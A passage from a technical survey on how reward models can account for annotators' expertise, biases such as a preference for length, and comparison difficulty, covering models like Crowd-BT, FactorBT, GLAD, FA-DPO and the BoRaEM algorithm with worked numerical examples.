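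Reversing someone's labels is right only if that person gets every kind of comparison backwards. The parameter β measures agreement with a reward fitted to everyone's labels, so it can also be negative for people with unusual values. If most annotators like detail and one prefers brevity, her labels are reliable by her own values, but the model may count them as votes for longer answers. Hosseini and colleagues also point out that reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so identifying the reversed annotators requires an outside assumption, such as a reliable majority.

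### Scatter and habit

Both β and q describe random errors, which some annotators make more often than others. A habit of choosing the longer answer is a systematic error. The difference is clearest when two answers are equally good. Then Δ is 0, and both models give each answer a 50% chance whatever the value of β or q. An annotator with the habit might pick the longer answer 75% of the time, and no β can reproduce this because β multiplies Δ, which is 0.

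The problem remains when one answer is better. One kind of annotator in the earlier example cannot check correctness (worth 2 points of reward) and sees only length (worth 0.5). The table shows how often she picks the better answer in each kind of pair, and the value of β or q that would fit that rate if the true rewards were known.

| Pair | True gap | Picks the better answer | β needed | q needed |
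|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct, one longer | 0.5 | 62% | 1 | 1 |
| Same length, one correct | 2 | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Correct and short against wrong and long | 1.5 | 38% | −0.33 | 0.31 |

The same person looks like an ideal annotator, a spammer or a mild adversary, depending on the pair. With equal numbers of the three kinds of pair, the best single β is about −0.08, which predicts rates of 49%, 46% and 47%. The model therefore treats her labels as guesses and discards the information they contain about length. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019) make the same criticism of Crowd-BT in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*. Crowd-BT gives biased workers a q near 0.5 and so learns nothing from their labels.

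That outcome assumes that the rewards are already right. In the example with 80% of annotators unable to check, the standard model ranks the long, wrong answer above the short, correct one. Annotators who cannot check agree with this ranking 62% of the time, and those who can check agree 18% of the time. A β estimated from this ranking on such pairs would be positive for annotators who cannot check and negative for those who can.

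The Linda problem shows why a negative β does not account for shared errors in general. A negative β could reproduce the wrong answer most people give to that problem, but the model would need a positive β for the same people on questions they answer correctly.

### Adding the habit to the model

A model can represent a habit by adding a separate term for the feature that the annotator follows. Shejole and colleagues describe a model of this type called BARP, short for Bias-Aware Ranking from Pairwise comparisons. It gives each annotator a bias for or against a group of items. If the group is long answers, the formula is

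P = σ(Δ + θx),

where x is 1 if only the first answer is long, −1 if only the second is, and 0 otherwise. An annotator with θ = 1 sees a long answer as worth 1 more than it is. When the answers are equally good, she picks the longer one 73% of the time.

Fang and colleagues place added terms like this in a broad family of extensions to the Bradley-Terry model. Another example is home advantage in sport, where a team's chance of winning depends on the venue as well as the difference in strength. Fang and colleagues also note that much of the statistical theory is still missing for versions whose effects differ from person to person.

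BARP on its own does not describe the annotator in the table. When two answers have the same length, x is 0, so the model expects her to pick the correct one 88% of the time instead of 50%. Her problem is that she cannot see correctness, and θ only changes how she responds to length. Putting the two parameters together gives

P = σ(βΔ + θx),

and with β = 0 and θ = 0.5 this formula reproduces all three of her rates exactly. An annotator who can check the facts but overrates length would instead have β = 1 and a positive θ. The two parameters thus separate missing knowledge from a habit, although a positive θ does not always indicate a bias. In the example, θ = 0.5 is simply the value that everyone places on length.

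Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, used ratings from eight mental health clinicians to fit a model with a similar structure. The clinicians scored five possible answers to each of 57 questions about triage and documentation, and the researchers converted the scores into pairwise preferences. Each clinician had a slope, which multiplies the gap as β does, and an offset, which is added to it. The researchers assumed that most differences between clinicians were legitimate, since some experts accept more answers than others. A low slope may therefore mean that a clinician found several options acceptable, not that the clinician knew less. The offset is a constant, so it shifts every comparison towards the option that comes first in the formula. To represent a preference for length, it would have to change sign depending on which option was longer.

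Bugakova and colleagues take another approach in their model, FactorBT. They assume that an annotator judges the content in a share a of the comparisons and responds only to irrelevant features in the rest. With length as the only feature,

P = aσ(Δ) + (1 − a)σ(hx),

where h is the strength of the annotator's reaction to length. For several features, hx becomes a sum with one term for each.

FactorBT and BARP differ in the same way as Crowd-BT and the scaled model. Suppose an annotator picks the longer of two equally good answers 75% of the time. FactorBT can fit this with a = 0.5 and a very large h, meaning that she judges half the pairs on content and always picks the longer answer in the other half. BARP can fit it with θ = 1.1. If the shorter answer is better by 5 points, FactorBT predicts that she will choose it 50% of the time, while BARP predicts 98%. FactorBT therefore better describes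 an annotator who sometimes doesn't read the answers, and BARP better describes one who reads them but gives length too much weight.

FactorBT also gives more weight to choices that go against an annotator's habit. With a = 0.5 and h = 2, choosing the longer of two answers with equal scores moves the score gap by 0.18, while choosing the shorter one moves it by 0.40. This makes sense because an annotator who usually prefers longer answers probably had a reason to choose the shorter one. It is also a reason not to simply remove biased annotators, as an earlier method did. Bugakova and colleagues object that removing them wastes good labels from people who are biased only when confused or tired.

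Their experiments mostly concern the position of items on the screen. They took Chen and colleagues' reading-difficulty comparisons and added simulated workers who always chose the passage on the left, until there were as many simulated workers as real ones. Only FactorBT's accuracy stayed stable. FactorBT was also the most accurate model before they added any simulated workers, which suggests that some of the real workers also favoured one side.

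The results on search engines were less clear. Bugakova and colleagues at Yandex asked 194 workers on the company's crowdsourcing platform to compare the first page of Google's results with the fifth page of Yandex's. Google should have won, but some workers could recognise Yandex from its design and tended to favour it. Only FactorBT and the standard Bradley-Terry model kept ranking Google higher as the researchers added simulated workers who always chose the left side.

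In a second dataset, the researchers had altered the queries they sent to Google, for example by shortening "Tom and Jerry" to "Tom", so Yandex should have won. They then added equal numbers of simulated workers who always chose the left side and workers who always chose Yandex. FactorBT and Crowd-BT both ranked Yandex higher, but Crowd-BT was more stable, even though it has no term for either bias. The researchers could not explain this and called for further study.

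Position bias is also unusually easy to remove, because an item's position has nothing to do with its quality. FactorBT requires the developer to list such irrelevant features in advance, and length does not belong on that list if longer answers are sometimes better. A reward model's input includes the answer's text, and therefore its length, but not its position on the screen. If every annotator adds 1 to the value of a long answer, σ(Δ + x) is identical to the standard model with a reward that is 1 higher for long answers. Comparing annotators can show that one favours length more than another, but it cannot show how much they should favour it.

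## How can the model represent how hard a comparison is to judge?

Each annotator's β or q stays the same from pair to pair, so it cannot represent the fact that nearly everyone judges long proofs badly. The model also needs a parameter that depends on the pair. Test designers have used such parameters since the 1960s because exam questions differ in difficulty, and crowdsourcing researchers adopted them in 2009. Preferences are more complicated because a comparison can be hard to judge for two different reasons.

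### Small gaps and hidden gaps

A comparison can be hard because the two answers are almost equally good, so the reward gap is small. It can also be hard when the gap is large but most annotators can't detect it, as with a sound proof and a flawed one. Annotators can choose the better answer at the same rate in both cases, since σ(βΔ) is about 60% for a gap Δ of 0.4 with β = 1 and for a gap of 4 with β = 0.1.

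With β fixed at 1, the standard model fits a reward gap of 0.4 to both pairs. That is right for the near-equal answers, but the gap between the sound proof and the flawed one should be ten times as large. The model therefore needs an extra parameter only when the answers differ in quality and annotators have trouble seeing the difference.

A more knowledgeable annotator can distinguish the cases. If she has β = 2 on both pairs, she picks the better of the near-equal answers 69% of the time and the sound proof more than 99.9% of the time.

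Small reward gaps between answers can also produce many wrong labels, even when nothing is hidden from the annotators. Sun and colleagues consider a case where the rewards of possible answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and every annotator has β = 1. Given two random answers, annotators pick the better one only 67.5% of the time. Doubling either the standard deviation or β raises this to 77.8%. A high rate of wrong labels is therefore not by itself evidence that errors in the answers were hard to see.

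### Difficulty in labelling and testing

The best-known crowdsourcing model with a difficulty parameter is GLAD, short for Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, designed it for labelling single items, such as photographs, that have a correct label. The probability that an annotator gives the correct label is

P(correct) = σ(expertise × ease).

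Ease is always positive, and difficulty is 1 divided by ease. Expertise can be zero or negative, and these values mean the same as they do for β. Everybody guesses on an extremely difficult item, whatever their expertise.

Item response theory, the statistical study of tests, has a different formula. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, apply it to crowdsourcing by treating annotators as test takers and items as questions. In its three-parameter form,

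P(correct) = c + (1 − c)·σ(a(ability − difficulty)).

The item's discrimination, a, determines how sharply the item separates strong annotators from weak ones. c is the chance that an annotator with very little ability guesses correctly. Simpler versions set a to 1 and c to 0.

The table compares a novice and an expert under these formulas. The novice's expertise or ability is 0.5, and the expert's is 2. The three items have an ease of 2, 0.5 and 0.05 in GLAD, and a difficulty of −1, 1 and 4 in item response theory, where the discrimination is 1.

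| Item | Annotator | GLAD | Item response, c = 0 | Item response, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Novice | 73% | 82% | 91% |
| Easy | Expert | 98% | 95% | 98% |
| Hard | Novice | 56% | 38% | 69% |
| Hard | Expert | 73% | 73% | 87% |
| Very hard | Novice | 51% | 3% | 51% |
| Very hard | Expert | 52% | 12% | 56% |

On the hard item, the expert's accuracy is 73% under both GLAD, σ(2 × 0.5), and item response theory without guessing, σ(2 − 1). Raising the item's discrimination from 1 to 3 in the item response model would raise the expert's accuracy to 95% and lower the novice's from 38% to 18%.

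In GLAD, greater difficulty moves every annotator's accuracy towards 50%. In item response theory, it shifts the whole curve, so without a guessing parameter accuracy falls towards zero, as Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) point out in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*. Accuracy near zero makes sense for an open-ended question, but when there are only two options, people who know nothing should be right half the time. Setting the guessing parameter c to 0.5 ensures this. Accuracy can still fall below 50% on a misleading item, such as one where a long, confident, wrong answer attracts most novices. GLAD can represent this only by giving those novices negative expertise, which would apply to every other item too.

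Han and colleagues also tested whether difficulty parameters are necessary. They used real labels from five dentists who looked for early tooth decay in thousands of X-rays and from online workers who judged whether one sentence implied another. They fitted each model, used it to simulate new datasets, and compared the simulated vote counts with the real ones. A classic model with parameters only for the annotators failed this test. Every model that passed had a difficulty parameter for each item and separate accuracies for each annotator on positive and negative items. A single difficulty parameter does not distinguish an X-ray that is hard because the decay is slight from one that is hard because a dentist overlooks a clear sign of it.

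### Does expertise matter more than difficulty?

Zhao, Zhang and Sukthankar (2018), in *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability*, conclude that estimating expertise well matters more than estimating difficulty well for predicting correct labels. They used GLAD to decide which labels to buy, repeatedly sending the item with the most uncertain label to the worker with the highest estimated expertise. In one test, 20 online workers had judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs were genuine, and two certified experts had supplied the correct answers. The method reached 75% accuracy with about 500 labels, while choosing workers at random took about 1,000.

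The experiment does not compare expertise with difficulty directly. Zhao and colleagues did not run a version without difficulty, and they left out their results on how accurate the difficulty estimates were. But GLAD's formula gives a reason to expect what they claim. If both labels are equally likely beforehand, the log-odds in favour of one label are

ease × (total expertise of those who chose it − total expertise of those who chose the other).

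An item's ease multiplies the weight of every vote on it equally, so once the expertise values are known, ease changes the probability the model assigns to a label but not which label is most probable.

In item response theory, an item's difficulty can change which label wins. When the discrimination parameter a is 1 and the guessing parameter c is 0, each vote adds the annotator's ability minus the item's difficulty to the log-odds of the chosen label. Suppose three novices with an ability of 0 choose label A, and an expert with an ability of 2 chooses label B. If the difficulty is −2, the novices' votes add 2 each and the expert's adds 4, so A wins by 6 to 4. If the difficulty is 1, each novice's vote adds −1 and the expert's adds 1. The model then gives B a probability of 98%, because novices are more likely to be wrong than right on an item this hard.

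Difficulty probably matters more for reward models than for GLAD, because GLAD infers each item's label separately, whereas a reward model scores all answers with one network. If annotators have trouble seeing a large difference in quality between answers about medicine doses, and the reward model treats that difference as small, it learns to give correct doses too little weight in every answer it scores.

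### A β for each annotator and pair

To carry GLAD over to comparisons, β can be the product of the annotator's expertise and the pair's ease:

P = σ(expertise × ease × Δ).

GLAD has no Δ and is the special case in which every gap has a size of 1. If a developer applied it directly to preference pairs, its estimate of ease would also have to reflect the size of the gap. For example, an annotator with an expertise of 2 would have an accuracy of 65% on two similar paragraphs with a gap of 0.3 and an ease of 1, and also on two proofs with a gap of 6 and an ease of 0.05. GLAD would assign both pairs the same difficulty. A model with a separate Δ can represent the difference between them, although it may not be able to learn that difference from one label per pair.

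Item response theory leads to the same product if β = e^(ability − difficulty), since this equals e^ability × e^(−difficulty). The version with guessing leads to a different model. Let k = σ(ability − difficulty) be the probability that the annotator is able to judge the pair, and suppose that she guesses otherwise. Then

P = kσ(Δ) + (1 − k)/2.

This is the correctness-channel model with q = (1 + k)/2, except that q now varies between pairs. Suppose a comparison of two doses has a difficulty of 1 and a reward gap of 5. A pharmacist with an ability of 2 picks the right dose 86% of the time, and a layperson with an ability of −2 picks it 52% of the time. If a comparison of a polite and a rude answer has the same reward gap but a difficulty of −5, the layperson is right 97% of the time.

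One β for the whole pair still has a weakness, because part of a gap can be visible while the rest is hidden. In the earlier example, where correctness is worth 2 and length 0.5, annotators who could not check correctness chose the correct, short answer 38% of the time, which no positive β can reproduce. The formula needs a β for each quality instead:

P = σ(2β_correctness − 0.5β_length).

Setting β_correctness = 0 and β_length = 1 gives 38%. But a reward model outputs a single number, so developers would have to name the qualities and score them separately.

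Some evidence suggests that β varies between prompts. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues had a language model compare search results for the same query and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to its judgements. The model also answered five yes-or-no questions about each document, such as whether it directly answered the query. Because the questions were the same for all queries, an item response model could use the answers to put the scores on a common scale. Excluding the most extreme 5% of queries at each end, the relevance gap corresponding to a Bradley-Terry gap of 1 ranged from 0.86 to 2.72. This is equivalent to β ranging from about 1.2 down to 0.4.

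After this adjustment, the correlation between a query's average score and its average grade from human annotators rose from 0.54 to 0.80. Schmidt and colleagues also fitted a constant for each query that shifts all its scores up or down, and some of the gain must come from this constant. The same language model made the comparisons and answered the questions, so it would probably miss the same flaws in both tasks.

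### The Expertise Problem

*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) is an early reward-learning paper in which β depends on both the annotator and the pair. Each annotator has a function that maps the two behaviours being compared to a β, which is highest in the annotator's speciality and falls off around it like a bell curve. Some pairs have a low β for every annotator. For chatbot answers, an example might be a comparison between medical and legal advice, which neither a doctor nor a lawyer can judge well.

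They tested the idea on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Four synthetic teachers compared clips of behaviour. An existing algorithm, PEBBLE, learned a reward model from their choices while training an agent. In one condition a randomly chosen teacher answered each query, and in the other the teacher with the highest β for that pair did. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the agents' final reward over five runs.

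| Who answers, and which pairs | Pole balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random teacher | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Highest β | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Highest β, similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Highest β, mix of criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Choosing the best teacher more than tripled the reward for walking. The improvement in pole balancing is less certain because the runs varied widely. In the first two rows, the algorithm favoured pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed. In the third row, it favoured pairs of similar clips, which are more likely to fall within a single speciality. That did not help with pole balancing, possibly because similar clips are less informative. They also tend to have smaller reward gaps, so avoiding hidden gaps can mean accepting small ones. In the last row, the algorithm combined the two criteria.

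These results show how much choosing the right teacher helps when the algorithm already has every teacher's β. Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave the selector the true values, which nobody has for real people, and they report that early attempts to estimate them were difficult. The experiment also improved the labels without changing how the reward is inferred from them, so it doesn't show whether using a β for each pair would recover the right reward from labels that a developer has already collected.

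### Pairs with a higher risk of a flipped label

Most language model developers do have to work with labels they have already collected, often without a record of who gave them. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, propose a method for this situation called FA-DPO, for Flipping-Aware Direct Preference Optimization. Like Crowd-BT, it treats each label as a Bradley-Terry choice that something, such as a distraction, may have reversed. The formula is the same, with q = 1 − ε, where ε is the probability of a flip, but ε depends on the pair instead of the annotator. A logistic function calculates it from six features:

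ε = σ(w0 + w1h1 + … + w6h6).

The features are the average and absolute difference of the two answers' lengths, log-probabilities under the language model, and current rewards. Training alternates between updating the weights w and updating the language model.

The estimated ε changes how much each label counts. Suppose the language model currently gives the two answers equal reward. The push towards the recorded choice is 0.5 in ordinary training, 0.3 if ε = 0.2, and zero if ε = 0.5. If ε = 0.8, the push is −0.3, so training favours the answer that the annotator rejected.

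Xu and colleagues reversed some of the labels in two datasets, trained models on them, and measured how often the models ranked answers correctly on a test set whose labels they had not reversed. The figures below are for Pythia-1B, a small language model.

| Labels reversed | UltraFeedback, standard DPO | UltraFeedback, FA-DPO | HH Golden, standard DPO | HH Golden, FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
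| 0% | 68% | 73% | 99% | 100% |
| 20% | 59% | 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 40% | 52% | 71% | 59% | 99% |

An eight-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern. With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels reversed, FA-DPO reached 79%, while the best of five other methods reached 67%.

The near-perfect recovery is due in large part to how the researchers chose which labels to reverse. They created a random logistic function of the same kinds of features, adjusted it until the desired share of pairs had a flip probability above 0.8, and reversed the labels of exactly those pairs. They restricted FA-DPO to the length features in these tests so that its assumptions would not match the flips perfectly. But in the case they plot, the flip probability FA-DPO learned had a correlation of 0.95 with the average length of the two answers.

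When a pair is hard to judge, annotators choose more or less at random, so their labels carry little information about which answer is better. In this experiment, by contrast, the affected labels were always reversed, so the model could recover their information by reversing them again. The 0% row is closer to a realistic test, because any noise in it was already in the data. In that row, FA-DPO's accuracy on UltraFeedback was 2.3 points higher than the best alternative's, but when another language model judged the answers, FA-DPO's won no more often than standard DPO's.

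In principle, ε can represent a hidden gap, because it limits how often the better answer wins, however large the gap is. It cannot represent a preference for long answers, because the features include the size of the difference in length but not which answer is longer. The model can therefore learn that annotators make more mistakes when lengths differ, but not that the mistakes favour the longer answer.

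### Can developers observe difficulty?

Developers can look for outside signs of difficulty instead of estimating it from the choices alone. The most obvious sign is disagreement between annotators. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) studied pairs of summaries that several people had compared. The 22 votes on one pair split evenly, while all 22 votes on another went to the same summary. They argue that agreement largely reflects the difference in quality, so disagreement would be a sign that the two summaries are close in quality.

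Some comparisons also seem to be hard because the difference in quality is easy to miss. In the same data, researchers agreed on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on the type, but on about 95% after discussing them. Discussion would settle little if the two summaries were equally good, so one person had probably often noticed something the other had missed, although some people may have just given way.

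To see how agreement affects training, Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each. Low-agreement pairs produced the worst reward model, and a deliberate mix of agreement levels produced the one with the highest test accuracy. But the mixed-set model's scores had a correlation of only 0.35 with experts' ratings of factual consistency, compared with 0.75 for the model trained on high-agreement pairs. The low figure may have little to do with agreement, because a model trained on a random sample with nearly the same mix of agreement levels reached 0.69.

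Agreement among annotators can reveal a hidden difference in quality between two answers only if some annotators notice it. If nobody can check a dose given in the answers and everyone prefers the longer one, the pair will look easy to judge.

Response time and stated strength are cheaper signs because they need only one annotator per pair. People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. In *ResponseRank* (2025), Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues use such signals to train a reward model. They sort a group of comparisons, such as those by one annotator, from the strongest apparent preference to the weakest, and train the reward model to give the stronger ones larger gaps. If s1, s2 and s3 are the predicted gaps for three comparisons in that order, each in favour of the chosen answer, training maximises

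e^s1 / (e^s1 + e^s2 + e^s3 + 1) × e^s2 / (e^s2 + e^s3 + 1) × e^s3 / (e^s3 + 1).

The 1 in each denominator represents a gap of zero, which encourages the model to score every chosen answer above the rejected one. When a group contains only one comparison, the expression reduces to the standard Bradley-Terry probability. Sorting each annotator's labels separately helps keep slow reading from being treated as a sign of weak preferences.

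Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signals of difficulty on MultiPref, a dataset with four human judgements for each pair. Using agreement between the four judgements raised the score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over standard training. Using annotators' ratings of their preference as slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response time worked poorly, and they suggest this was because annotators were also filling in other ratings and explanations, so the recorded time did not reflect the choice alone. In simulations, training with response times matched standard training with 61% to 83% of the data, but the simulations assumed that people choose faster when the gap between the two responses is larger.

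Stated strength and response time both depend on the gap the annotator perceives, so at best they track small gaps. A layperson who doesn't notice a wrong dose may quickly choose the longer answer and call her preference clear. A pharmacist who stops to look up the dose will take longer, although he has found the larger gap. ResponseRank has a similar problem with agreement, because it scores two answers close together when annotators split. This is right for two similar paragraphs, but wrong when one proof is sound and the other is flawed. The improvement on RewardBench 2 suggests that pairs of similar answers are common enough for the method to help on average.

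Developers can also change how difficult the comparisons are. Sun and colleagues propose asking annotators to compare answers to different prompts, because answers to the same prompt often have similar rewards. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the expected gap in reward is at least as large when the prompts differ. Suppose that rewards have a standard deviation of 1 among answers to the same prompt, and that the prompts' average rewards also have a standard deviation of 1. If β = 1, annotators pick the better answer 67.5% of the time when both answers come from the same prompt and 72.5% when they come from different prompts.

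The proof assumes that annotators are equally good at both kinds of comparison. In Daniels-Koch and Freedman's model they are not, because comparisons that cross specialities have the lowest β. In this example, the advantage of using different prompts disappears if doing so lowers β from 1 to about 0.7.

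## Can reward, expertise and difficulty be learned from the same labels?

A model with β, q or difficulty parameters has more unknowns than the standard model, and developers have to estimate all of them from the same choices. More labels reduce the random error in the estimates. But different combinations of reward, expertise and difficulty can give every label the same probability, and developers can't tell these combinations apart however many labels they collect. Statisticians call such parameters unidentifiable.

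### What the choices leave open

In the scaled model, P = σ(βΔ), the choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the reward gap Δ, so the labels can't determine the unit of reward, or its sign if β can be negative. Adding a difficulty parameter, as in P = σ(expertise × ease × Δ), creates another ambiguity, because a hard pair with a large reward gap can give every annotator the same probabilities as an easy pair with a small gap.

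| What is ambiguous | A change that fits equally well | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Double all rewards, halve every β | A convention about units |
| Sign | Reverse all rewards and every β | A reliable majority or gold labels |
| One annotator against another | Double one annotator's β, halve the gaps only she judged | Overlapping comparisons or a shared reward function |
| Difficulty of one pair | Halve its ease, double its gap | Features shared across pairs, annotators of known ability, or gold labels |

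Ambiguity in the scale of the rewards is harmless because normalization removes it. Shejole and colleagues shift and scale the rewards to have mean zero and root mean square 1, then rescale every β to compensate. Hosseini and colleagues divide each annotator's β by the largest one in absolute value. The sign matters much more, because a language model trained on reversed rewards would learn to write the worst answers it can.

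Comparing annotators requires some overlap in what they judge. Suppose one annotator prefers answer A to answer B 73% of the time and another prefers it 95% of the time. Their log-odds are about 1 and 3, so the second annotator's β is about three times the first's, whatever the difference in reward between the answers. More generally, Hosseini and colleagues prove that the choice probabilities determine every reward and every β, up to a constant, a scale and a sign, if chains of comparisons connect all the answers and chains of shared pairs with unequal rewards connect all the annotators whose β isn't zero.

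It is sufficient, but not necessary, for annotators to compare exactly the same pairs. If one annotator compares A with B and B with C, adding her log-odds for the two pairs gives her log-odds for A against C, which can be compared with those of a second annotator who sees only A and C. Reward modelling datasets often lack even this overlap, since an answer typically appears in only one comparison. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities are known, whereas a single label records only one choice. In practice, the annotators' labels are connected because one network scores all the answers. Hosseini and colleagues call this an optimisation mechanism, not an identifiability result.

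Difficulty is the hardest of the three to learn. Suppose each pair has one label and training can choose any positive ease for it. If the label agrees with the current scores, the best ease is infinite and the loss falls to 0. If the label contradicts the scores, the best ease is zero, where the loss is 0.69 and the label no longer affects the scores. Training can therefore treat every contradicting label as a guess on an impossible pair, so an early mistake in the scores never gets corrected.

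More labels on the same pair don't solve this in the product model, because they only make the estimate of ease × Δ more precise. They do help if annotators guess when they can't judge a pair, as in P = kσ(Δ) + (1 − k)/2 with k = σ(ability − difficulty). In the earlier example of two doses, the pharmacist was right 86% of the time and the layperson 52%, or 36 and 2 percentage points above chance. The ratio of 36 to 2 depends on the difficulty but not on Δ. If the two abilities are known, the ratio gives the difficulty, and either percentage then gives Δ.

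Difficulty can instead depend on features that many pairs share, such as the subject. Suppose a given difference in length changes the log-odds of a choice by 0.25 on medical questions and by 0.5 on other questions. If length has the same effect on reward for all questions, β must be half as large on medical questions. But people may care less about length when they ask about medicine, and that explanation fits the labels equally well.

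### Any reward fits some kind of chooser

These ambiguities are instances of a more general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. The observer wants to split this behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", the process, including any biases, that turns the reward into actions. The paper proves that for any reward function there is a planner that produces the observed behaviour. Watching the person in more situations therefore never rules out a reward function.

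An annotator who always picks the longer answer may want length and choose perfectly, want brevity and choose wrongly every time, or pick the longer answer regardless of what she wants. In the third case, her choices reveal nothing about her values. The sign ambiguity in the scaled model is the second case, in which both the reward and the planner are reversed relative to the first.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit the same data, fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Each of the three explanations above needs a program little longer than one that describes the behaviour itself. A realistic account has to specify the person's values and biases separately, so they expect it to be longer. Reversing both parts of the realistic account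 adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity does not determine the sign of the reward either. The argument is partly informal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic account is the shortest.

They conclude that inferring values requires "normative assumptions" about the person's reward or planner, which observation alone cannot supply. Estimating β can still be useful, because the result applies when the planner can be anything, whereas P = σ(βΔ) allows only planners that differ in a single number. This restriction is the normative assumption, and it is why so few ambiguities remain. If it is false, as with annotators who notice only length, the model can still converge on the wrong reward.

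### How BoRaEM estimates β and the rewards

Even when the parameters are identifiable, finding them is difficult. The log-likelihood has a single peak in the rewards when every β is fixed, and a single peak in each β when the rewards are fixed, but it can have several peaks when both are estimated together. Shejole and colleagues address this with BoRaEM, an algorithm named after the Boltzmann-rational model and expectation-maximisation. Expectation-maximisation, a standard method for models with hidden variables, alternates between computing the expected values of those variables and choosing the parameters that fit best given those values.

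The scaled model has no hidden variables of this kind, so they add one for each label, purely for convenience. Let η = β(r_chosen − r_rejected). The logistic function can be written as an average over a random variable ω, which follows what is called a Pólya-Gamma distribution:

σ(η) = ½ · e^(η/2) · E[e^(−ωη²/2)].

Once ω is known, the label's log-likelihood is η/2 − ωη²/2 plus a constant, which is quadratic in η and so easy to maximise.

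In the expectation step, the algorithm replaces each ω with its expected value under the current estimates,

κ = tanh(η/2) / (2η),

or 1/4 when η = 0. κ falls to 0.23 at η = 1 and 0.15 at η = 3, and is the same for −η as for η.

The maximisation step alternates between the annotators and the answers. With the rewards held fixed, the best β for an annotator has a closed form. If d is the current reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, then

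β = Σd / (2Σκd²),

where both sums run over that annotator's labels. Suppose an annotator judges ten pairs, each with a gap of 1, and chooses the higher-scored answer seven times. Then Σd = 7 − 3 = 4. Starting from β = 1, every κ is 0.231, so the new β is 4/4.62, or 0.87. If the rewards stay the same, the next round gives 0.849, and the values settle at 0.847, where σ(β) is exactly 70%. An annotator who splits five to five gets β = 0 immediately, and one who chooses the lower-scored answer seven times ends up at −0.847.

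With every β held fixed, the rewards r solve the linear system Hr = b. For each answer j, H_jj is the sum of β²κ over all labels that involve j, and H_jl is minus the same sum over the labels that compare j with l. The entry b_j is the sum of β/2 for every comparison j won and −β/2 for every one it lost. Requiring the rewards to sum to zero makes the solution unique.

The system is equivalent to a weighted average. Each label sets a target of 1/(2κβ) for the gap between the chosen answer and the rejected one, with weight κβ². When κ = 1/4, a label from an annotator with β = 1 has a target of 2 and a weight of 0.25. A label from an annotator with β = 0.5 has a larger target, 4, but a quarter of the weight. With β = −1 the target is −2, so the label counts in favour of the answer that the annotator rejected. If annotators with β = 1 choose one of two answers seven times and the other three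 times, the fitted gap is the average of seven targets of 2 and three of −2, which is 0.8.

### What the convergence proof covers

Shejole and colleagues analyse the maximisation step by arranging the products of β and reward in a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each answer. Every row is a multiple of the same list of rewards, so the table has rank 1. Each label gives information about the difference between two entries in one row. Recovering a rank-1 table from such differences is a well-studied problem. Under suitable conditions, every solution that no small change can improve is close to the best possible one.

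This guarantee covers only one maximisation step. For the whole algorithm, they show that no round reduces the likelihood and that the estimates approach a stationary point, where the likelihood is flat. That point may not be the global maximum. Even the global maximum is not unique, because reversing all the signs gives the same likelihood, and neither centring the rewards nor fixing their root mean square determines the sign.

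The conditions are also far from those in real datasets. The theorem assumes rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, which keeps every choice probability between 45% and 55% when β is between −1 and 1, but the algorithm rescales the rewards to a root mean square of 1. The number of labels must also be at least proportional to the number of annotators times the number of answers. In the larger of the two real datasets Shejole and colleagues use, that product is about 37 million, but there are only 250,249 labels, so the theorem doesn't apply there unless the constant of proportionality is tiny. The theorem is better evidence for the general approach than for the accuracy of any particular fit.

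### Real workers and added spammers

In the larger dataset, 4,091 crowdworkers judged which of two photographed people was older. The smaller one is Chen and colleagues' set of reading-difficulty judgements. The table shows how often each method ordered two items correctly and how long it took on the age dataset.

| Method | Faces | Reading passages | Time on faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry | 79.0% | 68.0% | 0.9 seconds |
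| Crowd-BT | 79.2% | 70.0% | 138 seconds |
| Scaled model, gradient descent | 79.2% | 69.5% | 83 seconds |
| Scaled model, BoRaEM | 79.2% | 69.6% | 6.6 seconds |

BoRaEM's clearest advantage over the other methods that estimate expertise is its speed. On the face dataset, estimating expertise improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, perhaps because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on pairs with a large age difference.

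The benefits were clearer when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the real workers. Some spammers chose at random, some always chose the same side, and some reversed the correct choice. As the share of spammers rose to 44%, the standard model's ranking became much worse, while the scaled models held up best, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT.

In fully simulated data with β drawn evenly between −1 and 1, methods that estimated β also did much better than those that did not. But reliable and reversed workers are about equally common in such data, so a majority rule would pick the wrong sign about half the time, and something else must have fixed the sign in these tests. When β was between 0 and 1, so that nobody reversed their choices, estimating it still helped when labels were plentiful. With few labels, estimating it lowered accuracy modestly because the estimates of each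 worker's β were poor. When annotators have only a handful of labels each, this is a reason to keep the model simple or to pull their β values towards a common average.

### Learning the sign along with a neural reward

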